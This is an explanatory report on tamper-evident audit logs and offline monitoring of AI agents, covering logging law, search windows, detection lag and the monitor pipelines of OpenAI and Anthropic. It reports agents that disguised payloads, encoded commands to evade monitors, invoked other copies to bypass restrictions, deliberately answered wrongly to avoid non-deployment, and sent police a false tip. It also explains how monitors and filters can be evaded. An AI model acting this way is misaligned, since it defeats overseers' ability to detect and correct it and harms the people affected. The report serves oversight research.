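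A signature shows that the holder of a secret key approved a record, so it matters who holds the key. Sharif's signing procedure uses the agent's key, although the draft also advises independent recorders to sign with their own keys. An intruder who took over an agent that held its own key could sign a false history. *AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026), a draft due to expire on 27 November 2026, gives the key to the platform that operates the log, so the agent cannot forge its own record.

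This protection takes little time. Sharif estimates about 0.1 milliseconds to put a record into a standard form, 0.01 milliseconds to hash it and one to two milliseconds to sign it. A certified time from an outside service takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, so the draft recommends requesting one per batch of records.

### What the chain cannot prove

A valid chain does not prove that the log contains every call. If the agent made a fourth payment through an unwrapped tool, the three hashes above would be the same. Finding that payment would require an independent log, such as the bank's.

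The chain also doesn't show whether someone has deleted records from its end. If an intruder deletes record 3, the remaining hashes, 213 and 103, still form a valid chain. A copy of record 3's hash, 268, in another system would expose the deletion, but only if the copy was made beforehand. If agents make 10,000 calls a day, or about seven a minute, copying the latest hash every minute leaves up to about seven of the most recent calls unprotected. Copying it every hour leaves up to about 417.

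The copies and the records should go into append-only storage, which accepts new entries but prevents changes to old ones or their deletion. The wrapper needs permission only to add entries, and the agent needs no access. An agent with an administrator's password could turn the restriction off.

Sharif recommends keeping two copies of the log. One is an ordinary database that staff can search quickly, and the other is append-only and belongs to someone other than the agent's operator, such as a compliance team. Comparing them hourly or daily would reveal a change to the searchable copy, but not a false entry that the wrapper had sent to both.

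Kühlewind and Birkholz add a transparency log for important records. The log is append-only and issues a receipt for each entry, so nobody can later deny that the entry existed. Operators who do not want to trust a single log can use several. The design still fails if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the parties collude. Kühlewind and Birkholz also allow each agent's operator to run its own storage and exchange records with the operators it deals with. This avoids a separate connection to an outside store but requires more trust in each operator.

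### Completeness against privacy

An investigator learns the most about what happened from a tool call's arguments and results, but these are also the most dangerous fields to keep. A shell command may contain a password, and a database query may return thousands of home addresses.

With redaction, the wrapper removes sensitive text before saving the entry. If it replaces every key with "[removed]", someone who steals the log gets no keys. But an investigator who finds that an agent sent a key to an outside server cannot tell which key it was, and staff may have to replace them all. Using a consistent label, such as "key-17" wherever the same key appears, avoids most of this problem. Redaction rules can also miss a password in an unusual format or delete harmless text that turns out to be evidence.

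Sharif's draft goes further and bans raw inputs and outputs from audit records, allowing only their hashes. The command that deleted the backups would appear only as a 64-character hash. An investigator who suspected that exact command could hash it and compare, but a single extra space would change the hash. The investigator also couldn't search for every command that mentioned `/backups`, so a log of hashes alone is nearly useless for discovering something nobody suspected. The draft allows operators to keep the raw data in a separate system with its own access controls, and monitoring searches would have to run there.

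Hashing a record's content may not keep it secret. Sharif's draft says that nobody can reverse the hash, but anyone can hash a guess and see whether it matches. The draft's own example accidentally shows this, because its hash for the payment's arguments begins d4735e3a265e16ee, as does the SHA-256 hash of the single digit 2. Real arguments are longer but may still be easy to guess. If someone knows everything about a payment except the amount, and it was under £10,000, there are only about a million possibilities, which a laptop can try in seconds. Adding a long random value to the content before hashing prevents this, provided the value stays secret, but an investigator then needs that value to check the content against its hash.

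Restricting access preserves the evidence better. The operator keeps the full content but encrypts it so that only certain auditors can read it, an option that Kühlewind and Birkholz want record formats to support. This delays review, and if the auditors lose their key, the evidence is gone. Automated monitors also need access, because they must read a command to flag it. In practice, the restriction keeps out other staff and intruders but makes the monitoring system a valuable target for attackers.

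The identifiers that join records also create a privacy problem, because a company that receives a trace identifier and a list of earlier participants can learn how large a job is and who took part in it. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest replacing the list with a meaningless code when a request leaves an organisation. Investigators elsewhere would then need that organisation's help to identify the participants.

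Erasing a record's content changes its hash, which breaks the hash chain, but people in the EU can, under certain conditions, require an organisation to erase their personal data. Sharif addresses this with a "tombstone" that replaces the content but keeps the original hash, so that a checker can accept the break. Someone could also use a tombstone to hide a tool call, so the power to create them needs as much protection as the log. Alternatively, the chain can contain only hashes, with the content stored separately, so that staff can delete the content without breaking the chain.

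### What law and standards require

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. An agent that filters job applications would normally count as high-risk, but a company's internal coding agent probably would not.

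Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those systems must log the time of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The Act does not specify which data other systems must record, as the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out. Article 12 also does not mention hash chains or any other form of tamper evidence.

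*Article 19* of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

None of these duties applied yet in December 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the law postponed the whole group of high-risk obligations that includes the logging articles. These obligations will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

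One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has formally published for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, lists only one such standard so far, on quality management.

Two standards on logging are in preparation. The European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC released a draft of their *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) for comment in May 2026. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 reached its final draft in the spring. This standard covers the general abilities a logging system needs and a common way of describing events.

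Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* has a much weaker status. It is an individual submission to the IETF, which anyone can make, and the IETF has not adopted it. The current version is dated 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027 unless Sharif renews it. Its account of the law is unreliable because it still gives August 2026 as the starting date for high-risk logging and wrongly claims that Article 12 requires logs to follow recognised standards. Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft is also an individual submission and expires on 11 March 2027.

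International guidance from a May 2026 AI safety meeting in Singapore makes auditability one of ten principles for managing agents. Authorised people should be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, during a run and afterwards. Under the guidance, developers should log tool calls with their arguments and outputs, as well as the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. Deployers should protect the logs and make tampering evident. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating software should keep their records consistent. The guidance has no legal force, but it covers more content than Article 12 does, and it includes the arguments and outputs that Sharif's draft would keep out of the audit record.

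## Choosing the period to search

An audit stream can hold months of records, so staff must choose which ones to search. The fixed past period they choose is called the retrospective window, and it needs a start, an end and a time zone. "November" is too vague because midnight in Philadelphia comes five hours after midnight UTC, so analysts using the two time zones would include different calls. A usable definition is every call from 00:00 UTC on 1 November up to, but not including, 00:00 UTC on 1 December. Excluding the end time prevents a call made at exactly midnight from falling into two consecutive windows.

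Staff also have to decide whether a search window goes by the time of each call or the time its record arrived. The choice determines which window a late record falls in.

### Records that arrive late

Suppose the last records from Friday 27 November stay on a developer's closed laptop until Wednesday 2 December. Staff search November's calls on 1 December, before those records arrive. On 1 January they search December's calls, which leaves out the late records because those calls took place in November. Nobody ever reads the late records, even though they reached storage and both searches ran correctly.

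The number of records missing when a window closes is roughly the number of calls per day multiplied by the average delay in days, provided the window is longer than the longest delay. If agents make 10,000 calls a day and 1% of the records arrive three days late, the average delay is 0.03 days and 300 records are missing. A search run as soon as a 30-day window closes would lack 300 of its 300,000 records, or 0.1%. A search run each midnight for the day just ended would lack all 100 of that day's late records, or 1% of the day's total.

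Staff can wait a few days before they search. In this example, waiting three days would recover every record, but real laptops sometimes stay closed for weeks. Searching by arrival time is safer because every record that reaches storage falls into exactly one window, however late it arrives. It also protects against an agent that can hold back its own records until the waiting period is over.

Searching by arrival time splits a single run across windows. The records from 27 November would appear among December's, separated from the earlier part of the same session. To avoid this, an analyst can use arrival time to find sessions with new records, then read each session from the beginning in the order of its calls, though this means reading some records twice.

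### Back-to-back and overlapping windows

The simplest schedule is to search the logs in consecutive windows with no gaps or overlap. This works well for an action that is plainly wrong on its own, such as deleting a database. It works less well for actions that look wrong only in combination, because the evidence may be split between two windows.

An agent might take six days, from first call to last, to copy a customer database in small pieces. If a reviewer searches the logs in back-to-back 30-day windows, the copying fits inside one window only if it starts in that window's first 24 days. If it starts at a random time, it has a one in five chance of running past the end. In general, back-to-back windows of length W split a pattern of length L with probability L/W when L is shorter than W, and always split a longer pattern.

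A monitor can still catch a pattern that is split between two windows. Suppose the agent makes seven exports exactly a day apart, and the monitor flags any 30-day window that contains at least five. The boundary between windows can fall in any of the six gaps between exports, but only two of those gaps leave both windows with fewer than five, by dividing the exports into three and four or four and three. If the exports are equally likely to start at any time in a window, the monitor will miss the pattern one time in fifteen.

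Overlapping windows of W days start every S days, where S is smaller than W. When a pattern begins, the latest window has been open for less than S days, so it has more than W − S days left and contains all of any pattern that lasts W − S days or less. If a pattern lasts L days, where L is between W − S and W, the chance that it is split is (L − (W − S))/S. The table applies these formulas to 30-day windows.

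| A new window starts every | Longest pattern always kept whole | Chance of splitting a 6-day pattern | Chance of splitting a 26-day pattern | Times each record is read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | none | 20% | 87% | 1 |
| 24 days | 6 days | 0 | 83% | 1.25 |
| 7 days | 23 days | 0 | 43% | 4.3 |
| 1 day | 29 days | 0 | 0 | 30 |

Overlapping the windows enough to fit every six-day pattern inside one of them adds only a quarter to the reading, but doing the same for three-week patterns multiplies the reading by more than four. For simple counts, a program can avoid rereading by saving each day's number of exports and adding up the last 30 totals. The savings are smaller for a monitor model that has to read the transcripts again. Overlapping windows also produce several flags for one incident, which staff can merge using the record identifiers.

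### How far back a search can reach

How long the operator keeps records limits how long a period staff can search. If the operator keeps records for R days and staff wait g days for late ones, the longest complete window is R − g days. With 30 days' retention and a three-day wait, that is 27 days, because the first three days of a 30-day window would already have been deleted. If a new 27-day window started every week, the longest pattern certain to fall entirely within one window would be 20 days.

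Deletion also limits how far back staff can search after they discover a problem. If they learn that an agent sent a password to an outside server, they will want to know whether it had done so before, but any record of that may have been deleted when the retention period ended.

Customers, by contrast, often want the AI developer to keep nothing. Some of Anthropic's business customers had agreements for zero data retention, but *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* set out an exception from 9 June 2026. For Claude Mythos 5, Claude Fable 5 and later models of similar ability, these customers had to accept 30 days' retention of prompts and outputs on every platform that offered the models. Prompts and outputs include an agent's tool calls and their results, so the retained data contains much of what an audit stream would.

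Anthropic argued that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping the model will answer one. Each version may look like an ordinary failed attempt, but the attack is unmistakable when the whole series is read together. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also be spread over many requests. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) added the theft of customers' login credentials, which is hard to detect without a record of normal use for comparison. A monitor that discards each exchange after checking it cannot make that comparison.

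Anthropic employees could read a conversation only if a monitor had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers used software that prevented copying, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they opened customer data. Anthropic automatically deleted the data after 30 days unless a safety investigation or the law required keeping it longer.

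Many customers accepted the reasoning but still could not use the models, particularly in regulated industries. A bank that lets another company hold its data may have to notify its customers and change contracts. Rules also restrict who may see confidential legal advice, unpublished financial information or reports on drug safety. If a rule requires the reviewer to be the bank's own employee, promises that other reviewers will be careful do not satisfy it.

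On 1 September Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window, which moves forward as new traffic arrives, and send any flags to the customer's staff, so no Anthropic employee has to review them. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August. Anthropic's version was due to reach customers in phases from the autumn, and by 23 November enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers, according to *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026).

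The compromise settles who holds the copy, but it does not restore the arrangement some customers had before, in which no copy was kept. Popular AI (2026) raised this objection in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*, shortly before the announcement. A stored copy can leak, and a court can order a company to hand it over, wherever it is. But searching for a pattern across a month of requests requires some record of them, so it conflicts with the aim of keeping no copy.

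Moving the copy also affects which kinds of misuse the monitoring helps against. If a thief is using a bank's stolen credentials, the bank is the victim and has good reason to act on a flag, but if the bank's own staff are misusing the model, the flag goes to their employer. An attacker might also divide the work among accounts at several companies, and separate searches of each company's data could easily miss this. Anthropic does not explain in its announcement whether its systems can compare one customer's traffic with another's.

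Anthropic allowed eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the new system was ready. By its own argument, it could not detect slow or scattered attacks through those accounts in the meantime.

### Detection lag

The search schedule limits how soon staff can discover an agent's action. If a search window closes every S days, staff wait g days for late records, and the search and review take p days, then the detection lag averages S/2 + g + p days and can reach S + g + p. With a three-day wait and two days of work, the lag for weekly searches averages 8.5 days and can reach 12. For monthly searches, it averages 20 days and can reach 35. These figures assume that the first search to include the action catches it.

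Anthropic took far longer to discover a false tip that one of its models sent to the Philadelphia police. During an automated test, the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July 2026 it reached a police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. Anthropic acknowledged that the page contained no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

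According to a police statement reported in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic notified the police on 7 October and said it had discovered the incident on 28 September. The detection lag was therefore 72 days, and the notification came 81 days after the police received the tip. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable and said the company must strengthen its safeguards.

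Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, says that this and the other cases the company had identified had "minimal real-world impact". The tip had little impact partly because the police department's system marked it as spam, so it never reached homicide investigators. If it had, detectives could have spent weeks on a lead that Anthropic could have withdrawn the next day.

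Anthropic's 30-day rule covers customers' data, not internal tests like this one. If the company had deleted its test records on the same schedule, it would have lost the evidence six weeks before it discovered the tip. Discovery can take even longer than 72 days. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that one of the unauthorised intrusions Anthropic found in 2026 happened in January but was not discovered until August.

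Estimates of detection lag based on known cases are also too low, because they leave out incidents that staff have yet to find. A list of July's incidents drawn up in October will not include any that staff discover in December, and those will have longer lags than any on the list.

### Waiting or blocking

A blocking monitor with access to the page could have stopped the tip. All the evidence was available when the model submitted the form: the form belonged to a police department, the model claimed to have seen someone, and the page contained no description that person could match. Nothing in the next 72 days made the tool call look worse. Even a crude rule against submitting forms would have stopped the tip, but it would also have blocked harmless tasks such as filling in a search box.

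For other behaviour, some of the evidence appears only after the call. An export of 500 customer records may be routine, but it looks suspicious once the agent has made six such exports in six days. An offline monitor can read all six together.

Staff can also repeat an offline search for as long as the records last, whereas a blocking monitor checks each call once, with the model and rules in use at the time. After learning of a new kind of attack, staff can look for it in old activity, or they can run a better monitor over records that an earlier one passed. Similarly, when Anthropic found that its first search for intrusions had missed some transcripts, it extended the search to a far larger collection.

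Another weakness of blocking is that a refusal gives the agent information. The agent can reword a blocked command and try again, much as an attacker does in best-of-N jailbreaking. If each new wording had an independent 1% chance of getting past the monitor, at least one of a hundred attempts would get through about 63% of the time. A later search could easily find a hundred refusals in a row, provided the wrapper records blocked calls as well as completed ones. A monitor that counts refusals as they happen could stop the run much sooner.

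Waiting does more damage when the harm continues. If an agent makes a mistaken payment of £500 every day, a lag of 72 days costs £36,000, and weekly searches with an average lag of 8.5 days would reduce that to about £4,250. Quick review, such as the 30-minute alerts that OpenAI aims for, therefore helps much more with repeated payments than with a single mistake such as publishing a password.

Submitting a form to a stranger's website is closer to publishing a password, since the sender usually can't take it back. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* that, in addition to the police tip, Anthropic's agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department, which processed none of them.

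Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". This is stricter than blocking, because it removes the tool instead of checking each call. It also prevents any test that needs the live web, so it makes most sense as a temporary step. An operator that cannot give up the web could reasonably check calls before they run if they reach outsiders or cannot be undone, and review the rest by searching the logs later.

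### What a fixed window tells an outsider

People outside a company usually cannot search its records, so they depend on reports about a stated period. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for example, the AI evaluation organisation METR assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR tested the companies' most capable internal models at the time and could read the models' raw reasoning. The companies also gave it non-public information about how they used and monitored AI.

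METR assessed whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust against attempts to find it and shut it down. METR based this judgment on tests and information from the companies, not on a search of every tool call in those four weeks, so an outsider cannot use it to establish that no agent tried.

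The conclusion also applies only to the period searched. A company can give its agents a stronger model or wider permissions the day after that period ends, making the assessment out of date. METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially in the coming months, and it tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. In June, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, which it called a substantial increase in capability, so METR's reassuring finding about robustness cannot be assumed to hold for agents that run on it.

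An advantage of having the assessor fix the dates before seeing the results is that the company can't choose a period because it had no incidents. Suppose serious incidents occur at random, on average once a month. Each month then has about a 37% chance of having none, but the chance of at least one such month in a year is more than 99%. A company that chose its month afterwards could therefore almost always present one with no serious incidents. METR designed its exercise to repeat periodically instead of following public releases, which gives companies less opportunity to pick a convenient time.

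The companies still had some control over what the public learned. Each could withdraw silently before it approved the use of its non-public information, and could redact or anonymise that information. METR noted redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected some of its decisions, including which redactions it challenged.

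## How the records are searched and flagged

Staff cannot read every record, even within a chosen window. If an organisation's agents complete a million runs a week and each takes ten minutes to read, reading them all would take more than 4,000 people working full time. Software therefore has to filter out nearly all the runs before anyone reads them, and it will sometimes filter out runs that someone should have read.

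### From rules to reviewers

A typical pipeline has four stages, starting with the cheapest.

| Stage | What enters | What happens | What leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Every audit record in the window | A program compares each record with fixed patterns | Runs with at least one match |
| Monitor model | The transcripts of those runs | An AI model reads the actions in context | Flags, each with a severity and a reason |
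| Filter | The flags | Another model removes familiar false alarms and summarises the rest | A short list of summaries |
| Human review | The summaries and the transcripts behind them | People decide whether the agent did something wrong | Incidents to investigate |

A program can flag some suspicious behavior in an agent's records without using an AI model. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) uses single-event rules, which match a pattern in one action, such as the path of a password file. It also uses sequence rules, which match an action only if something relevant came before it, such as sending data to an outside web address twenty calls after opening a file of passwords.

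A match doesn't mean the agent did anything wrong, because the user may have asked it to move the passwords to a new password manager. The monitor model reads the transcript to check whether the user did. If the move produces hundreds of similar flags that week, the filter can remove them. A reviewer reads the remaining summaries and opens the transcripts that look worrying.

Rules cost almost nothing to run, but they miss anything their writers did not foresee, such as a password file with an unusual name. A monitor model can recognise that file, but it makes mistakes, and the operator pays for all the text it reads. OpenAI skips the rules and has a model read nearly every run of its internal coding agents. Anthropic has models read samples, and uses simple features of the traffic, such as whether a reply contains a tool call, to decide how large each sample should be.

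### When bad runs are rare

Suppose that 10 of the million weekly runs are bad and that a monitor reads them all. It flags 80% of the bad runs (its recall) and 0.1% of the harmless ones (its false alarm rate). A filter then keeps 90% of the flagged bad runs and 2% of the flagged harmless ones.

| | Bad runs | Harmless runs | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 999,990 | 1 in 100,000 |
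| After the monitor | 8 | about 1,000 | 1 in 126 |
| After the filter | about 7 | about 20 | about 1 in 4 |

A monitor that is wrong about only one harmless run in a thousand still produces flags that are wrong more than 99% of the time. If r is the recall, f the false alarm rate and b the base rate (the share of all runs that are bad), then:

share of flags that are right = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

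When b is tiny, most flags are false alarms. Raising the recall from 80% to 100% would find two more bad runs a week but leave about 99% of the flags wrong. Halving the false alarm rate would nearly double the share of flags that are right.

The filter reduces the reading from about 168 hours a week, or four full-time jobs, to under five hours. But it discards an average of 0.8 bad runs a week, or about 42 a year, in addition to the two a week that the monitor misses. The whole pipeline finds 72% of the bad runs.

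That loss is worth accepting if reviewers have little time. Suppose they can read only 27 runs a week. If they picked 27 of the monitor's 1,008 flags at random, they would find a bad run about once every five weeks. With the filter, they would find about seven a week. An organisation with four full-time reviewers would find more bad runs without the filter, provided the reviewers stayed alert.

Someone who reads 125 false alarms for every real problem could easily become careless. A similar problem seems to affect Claude Code, which asks its user to approve shell commands that are not on the user's list of allowed ones. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), employees' reviews of these commands seem weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. Anthropic thinks this is probably because almost none of the reviews turn up anything malicious,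 so users are not very cautious.

Reviewers can also dismiss a correct flag. In 2026 Anthropic found that people had sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use too long. By that spring, problems were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them.

Bad runs may be as rare as one in 100,000. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of the document Anthropic released with Claude Mythos Preview, gives some rates from the company's monitoring. The model got round a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its completions, or single replies (100 in a million), and was clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002% (two in a million). These rates include only what the monitoring found, and a run contains many completions, so the share of runs with a problem could be considerably higher.

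An operator has to measure the 2% in the example on harmless runs that the monitor has already flagged. Those are the harmless runs that look most like bad ones, so a filter that rejects 98% of ordinary runs may reject a much smaller share of them.

### OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its own staff use. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's reasoning models. Tarre reports that it read the full conversation, including the user and developer messages, the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their outputs. It then gave the conversation a category and a severity level.

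The monitor reviewed each interaction within 30 minutes of its end. If an agent did something harmful in the first minute of a five-hour session, the review could come almost five and a half hours later. OpenAI said that shorter delays would make the system more useful for security and might eventually allow actions to be checked before the agent takes them.

Over five months the monitor read tens of millions of runs. None of the real conversations reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 reached the moderate level, and OpenAI's safety and security teams reviewed them. That is about 46 a week and, if "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, at most one run in 20,000. Many of the 1,000 came from staff deliberately testing the system, so the rate in ordinary work was lower.

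In one case, an agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it. It disguised suspicious content and built a payload in small steps so that no single step looked obviously wrong, then switched to a method that respected the restriction. Rules that check one call at a time would probably miss this kind of behaviour, but a model that reads the whole run can connect the steps. OpenAI also found agents that encoded commands to get past monitors, called other versions of themselves to get around restrictions, and tried to upload files to the public internet.

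OpenAI concluded that its agents were too willing to work around restrictions to reach a user's goal. It saw no sign that they had goals beyond the task. In the "Access is denied" case, the company's own instructions had encouraged the behaviour. Changing those instructions made similar incidents less frequent but did not end them.

Less than 0.1% of the traffic went unmonitored, mostly from custom or local setups. If the same is true of runs, that could be up to 20,000 in 20 million. Agents in these unusual setups may also lack other standard safeguards, so the unmonitored runs are not a random sample.

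OpenAI reported that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and others that nobody had reported. This is encouraging, but employees report only what they notice, so the comparison does not test the monitor on well-hidden misbehaviour. The monitor also scored perfectly in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, though OpenAI acknowledged that the test was easier in several respects than real use. It said it could not yet confidently measure how much the monitor missed in real traffic.

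A model acting as a monitor might be lenient towards another copy of itself. OpenAI reduces this risk by having several monitors, including older models, read each run. Anthropic tested for this with small sets of invented situations in which Claude Mythos Preview, acting as a monitor, could overlook bad behaviour by another copy. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports no concerning behaviour, but a model wrote the situations, they were probably not very realistic, and the grading was largely automatic.

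### Anthropic's path to fifty runs a week

Anthropic's pipeline relies more on filtering. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 read a sample of the code edits and shell commands that employees' coding agents made, together with the earlier part of each run. Anthropic reported about 10,000 flags a week. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, removed common false alarms, summarised the remaining flags, and repeatedly condensed the summaries. A researcher read the final summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

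By April, Anthropic had two monitors, both using Claude Opus 4.6. The first read only the agent's replies, including the reasoning. The second also read the prompts behind them, and it checked everything the first had flagged. Each flagged about 1% of the internal traffic it read. A further stage removed 95% of the second monitor's flags, and Anthropic used summaries of summaries to bring about 30 of that monitor's cases a week to a researcher. In all, researchers read about 50 full runs a week.

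If there were still 10,000 flags a week, removing 95% would leave 500, ten times as many as the researchers read. The order of the summaries would therefore matter about as much as the filter. A bad run could remain flagged after every automatic check and still go unread because 50 others looked worse.

Ordering by danger is probably why the two mass deletions of cluster jobs described earlier never reached the researchers. Anthropic regularly changed its filters without measuring how many bad runs they discarded. In its one test of this stage, the filter kept four of five planted transcripts.

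Anthropic let the monitor that saw prompts reason before giving a verdict, which made it more thorough. The share of traffic it flagged rose from 0.3% to 1%, though some of the increase may reflect changes in what employees were doing, because the two measurements come from different periods. Whatever the cause, with three times as many flags, the filter has to screen out more runs unless people read more of them.

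People were still reading only about 50 runs a week by the summer, according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Claude Opus 4.8 had by then replaced Opus 4.6 as the monitor that saw prompts, and about half the text from the common agent scaffolds passed through it at some point. On 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its most capable agents. Unless it also added reviewers, people would read a smaller share of the monitored runs.

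When reviewers find something strange, they report it on the company's internal chat system, and staff decide how much effort to put into investigating it. Staff are more likely to assign a team to a major problem than to a rare failure with no clear route to serious harm. Anthropic had not evaluated how well these investigations work. It expected them to catch blatant misbehaviour, but not to reliably catch misbehaviour that leaves ambiguous evidence.

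### Letting rules choose what the model reads

OpenAI's approach requires a model to read nearly everything, and Anthropic's sampling leaves some runs unread by chance. Zhang and colleagues tried a compromise in which every action is checked against a set of rules, which they call a gate, and a model audits only the actions that match. They designed the gate to work before an action runs, but tested it mostly on saved runs, so the results are also relevant to reviewing records afterwards.

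The runs came from OpenAgentSafety, a public benchmark of 356 office tasks in a simulated company. The agents had a shell, files, a browser and a chat program in which simulated colleagues sometimes pressed them to do something unsafe. Zhang and colleagues took runs by Claude 3.7, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 and kept only the 303 on which an automatic check of the final state and an AI judge agreed. Leaving out the disputed runs makes the comparison more reliable, but the remaining runs are probably easier to judge than the average run.

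The gate began with a single rule that selected any action able to change something or send information out. A model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, then rewrote the rules and the auditor's instructions over five rounds, using examples of what the monitor had got wrong. Zhang and colleagues accepted a revision only if it raised this score:

J = recall − false alarm rate − 0.1 × (token cost / original token cost)

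Tokens are the small units of text that models process and providers charge for. Under this formula, halving the original cost counted as much as catching five more unsafe runs in every hundred.

The final test covered 149 runs, 81 of them unsafe, on tasks not used in the tuning. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was also the auditor.

| Method | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs flagged | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
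|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model audits every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Original gate | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Tuned gate | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned gate saved 69% of the tokens and halved the false alarms, but it caught 59 unsafe runs, compared with 66 for the full audit. The original gate's poor result is harder to explain only by which actions it selected, because it sent more than four-fifths of all actions to the auditor. The auditor's original instructions were probably a large part of the problem, so an operator might gain as much from rewriting those instructions as from choosing better rules for the gate.

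Ten unsafe runs were caught only by the full audit. In five of them, the gate had skipped the crucial action. Two of these actions were browser clicks that the benchmark recorded by element number, without the text of the button or link, so no rule could identify what the agent had clicked. The other three were a software upgrade, a call made through Python and a final report. In the remaining five, the auditor saw the relevant actions but judged them too leniently.

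The definition of a flag also affected the comparison. The auditor could call an action benign, suspicious or malicious, and a run counted as caught after one malicious verdict or three suspicious ones. If only malicious verdicts had counted, the tuned gate would have caught 63.0% and the full audit 61.7%. Much of the full audit's advantage came from having more chances to reach three suspicious verdicts.

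Zhang and colleagues counted a run as flagged whenever Anthropic's safety system refused the audit request, so some detections did not come from the auditor's judgment. Most refusals occurred because the run contained harmful material. In one case, the word "silently" in a task about taking screenshots triggered a refusal. Fourteen of the tuned gate's 59 detections came only from refusals. Without refusal-only detections, the gate would have caught at least 55.6% of the unsafe runs, and the full audit at least 64.2%.

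The low false alarm rate is also uncertain. The 5.9% figure comes from four false alarms in 68 safe runs, and on a separate set of 33 safe runs the tuned gate flagged eight, or 24.2%. Even at 5.9%, a million mostly harmless runs would produce about 59,000 false alarms, too many for the gate to work as the only check. More than half the test runs were unsafe, so the benchmark is useful for comparing methods but of little use for predicting the queue that reviewers would face.

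The savings may be larger when most runs are harmless. Zhang and colleagues also simulated two groups of cooperating agents, with ten attacks and ten harmless runs for each group. The monitor caught every attack and raised no false alarms, with or without the gate. The gate saved 82% of the tokens for one group and 86% for the other. Ten harmless runs are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of about 26%.

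In offline review, a model can read the finished run once from beginning to end, which takes less compute than auditing every action. Zhang and colleagues did not test this approach. A gate might save much less compute compared with a single reading than compared with auditing every action, but it could still help decide which runs to read.

### What reasoning adds to the record of calls

Zhang and colleagues gave their auditor the agent's recorded reasoning as well as its actions, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's monitors also read reasoning. A tool wrapper normally doesn't record the agent's plans or motives. Reasoning alone was more useful to a monitor than actions alone in OpenAI's tests, described earlier. *Monitoring Monitorability* concludes that detection is generally quite poor when a monitor sees only actions or very short reasoning.

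One of its examples is a test in which OpenAI gave a model a multiple-choice question about cybersecurity and told it that it would not be deployed if it turned out to have advanced knowledge of the subject. In its reasoning, the model decided to choose answer C because C was wrong. The answer alone would look like an honest mistake, so a reviewer would have no reason for suspicion even if a wrapper had recorded every field of the call that submitted it.

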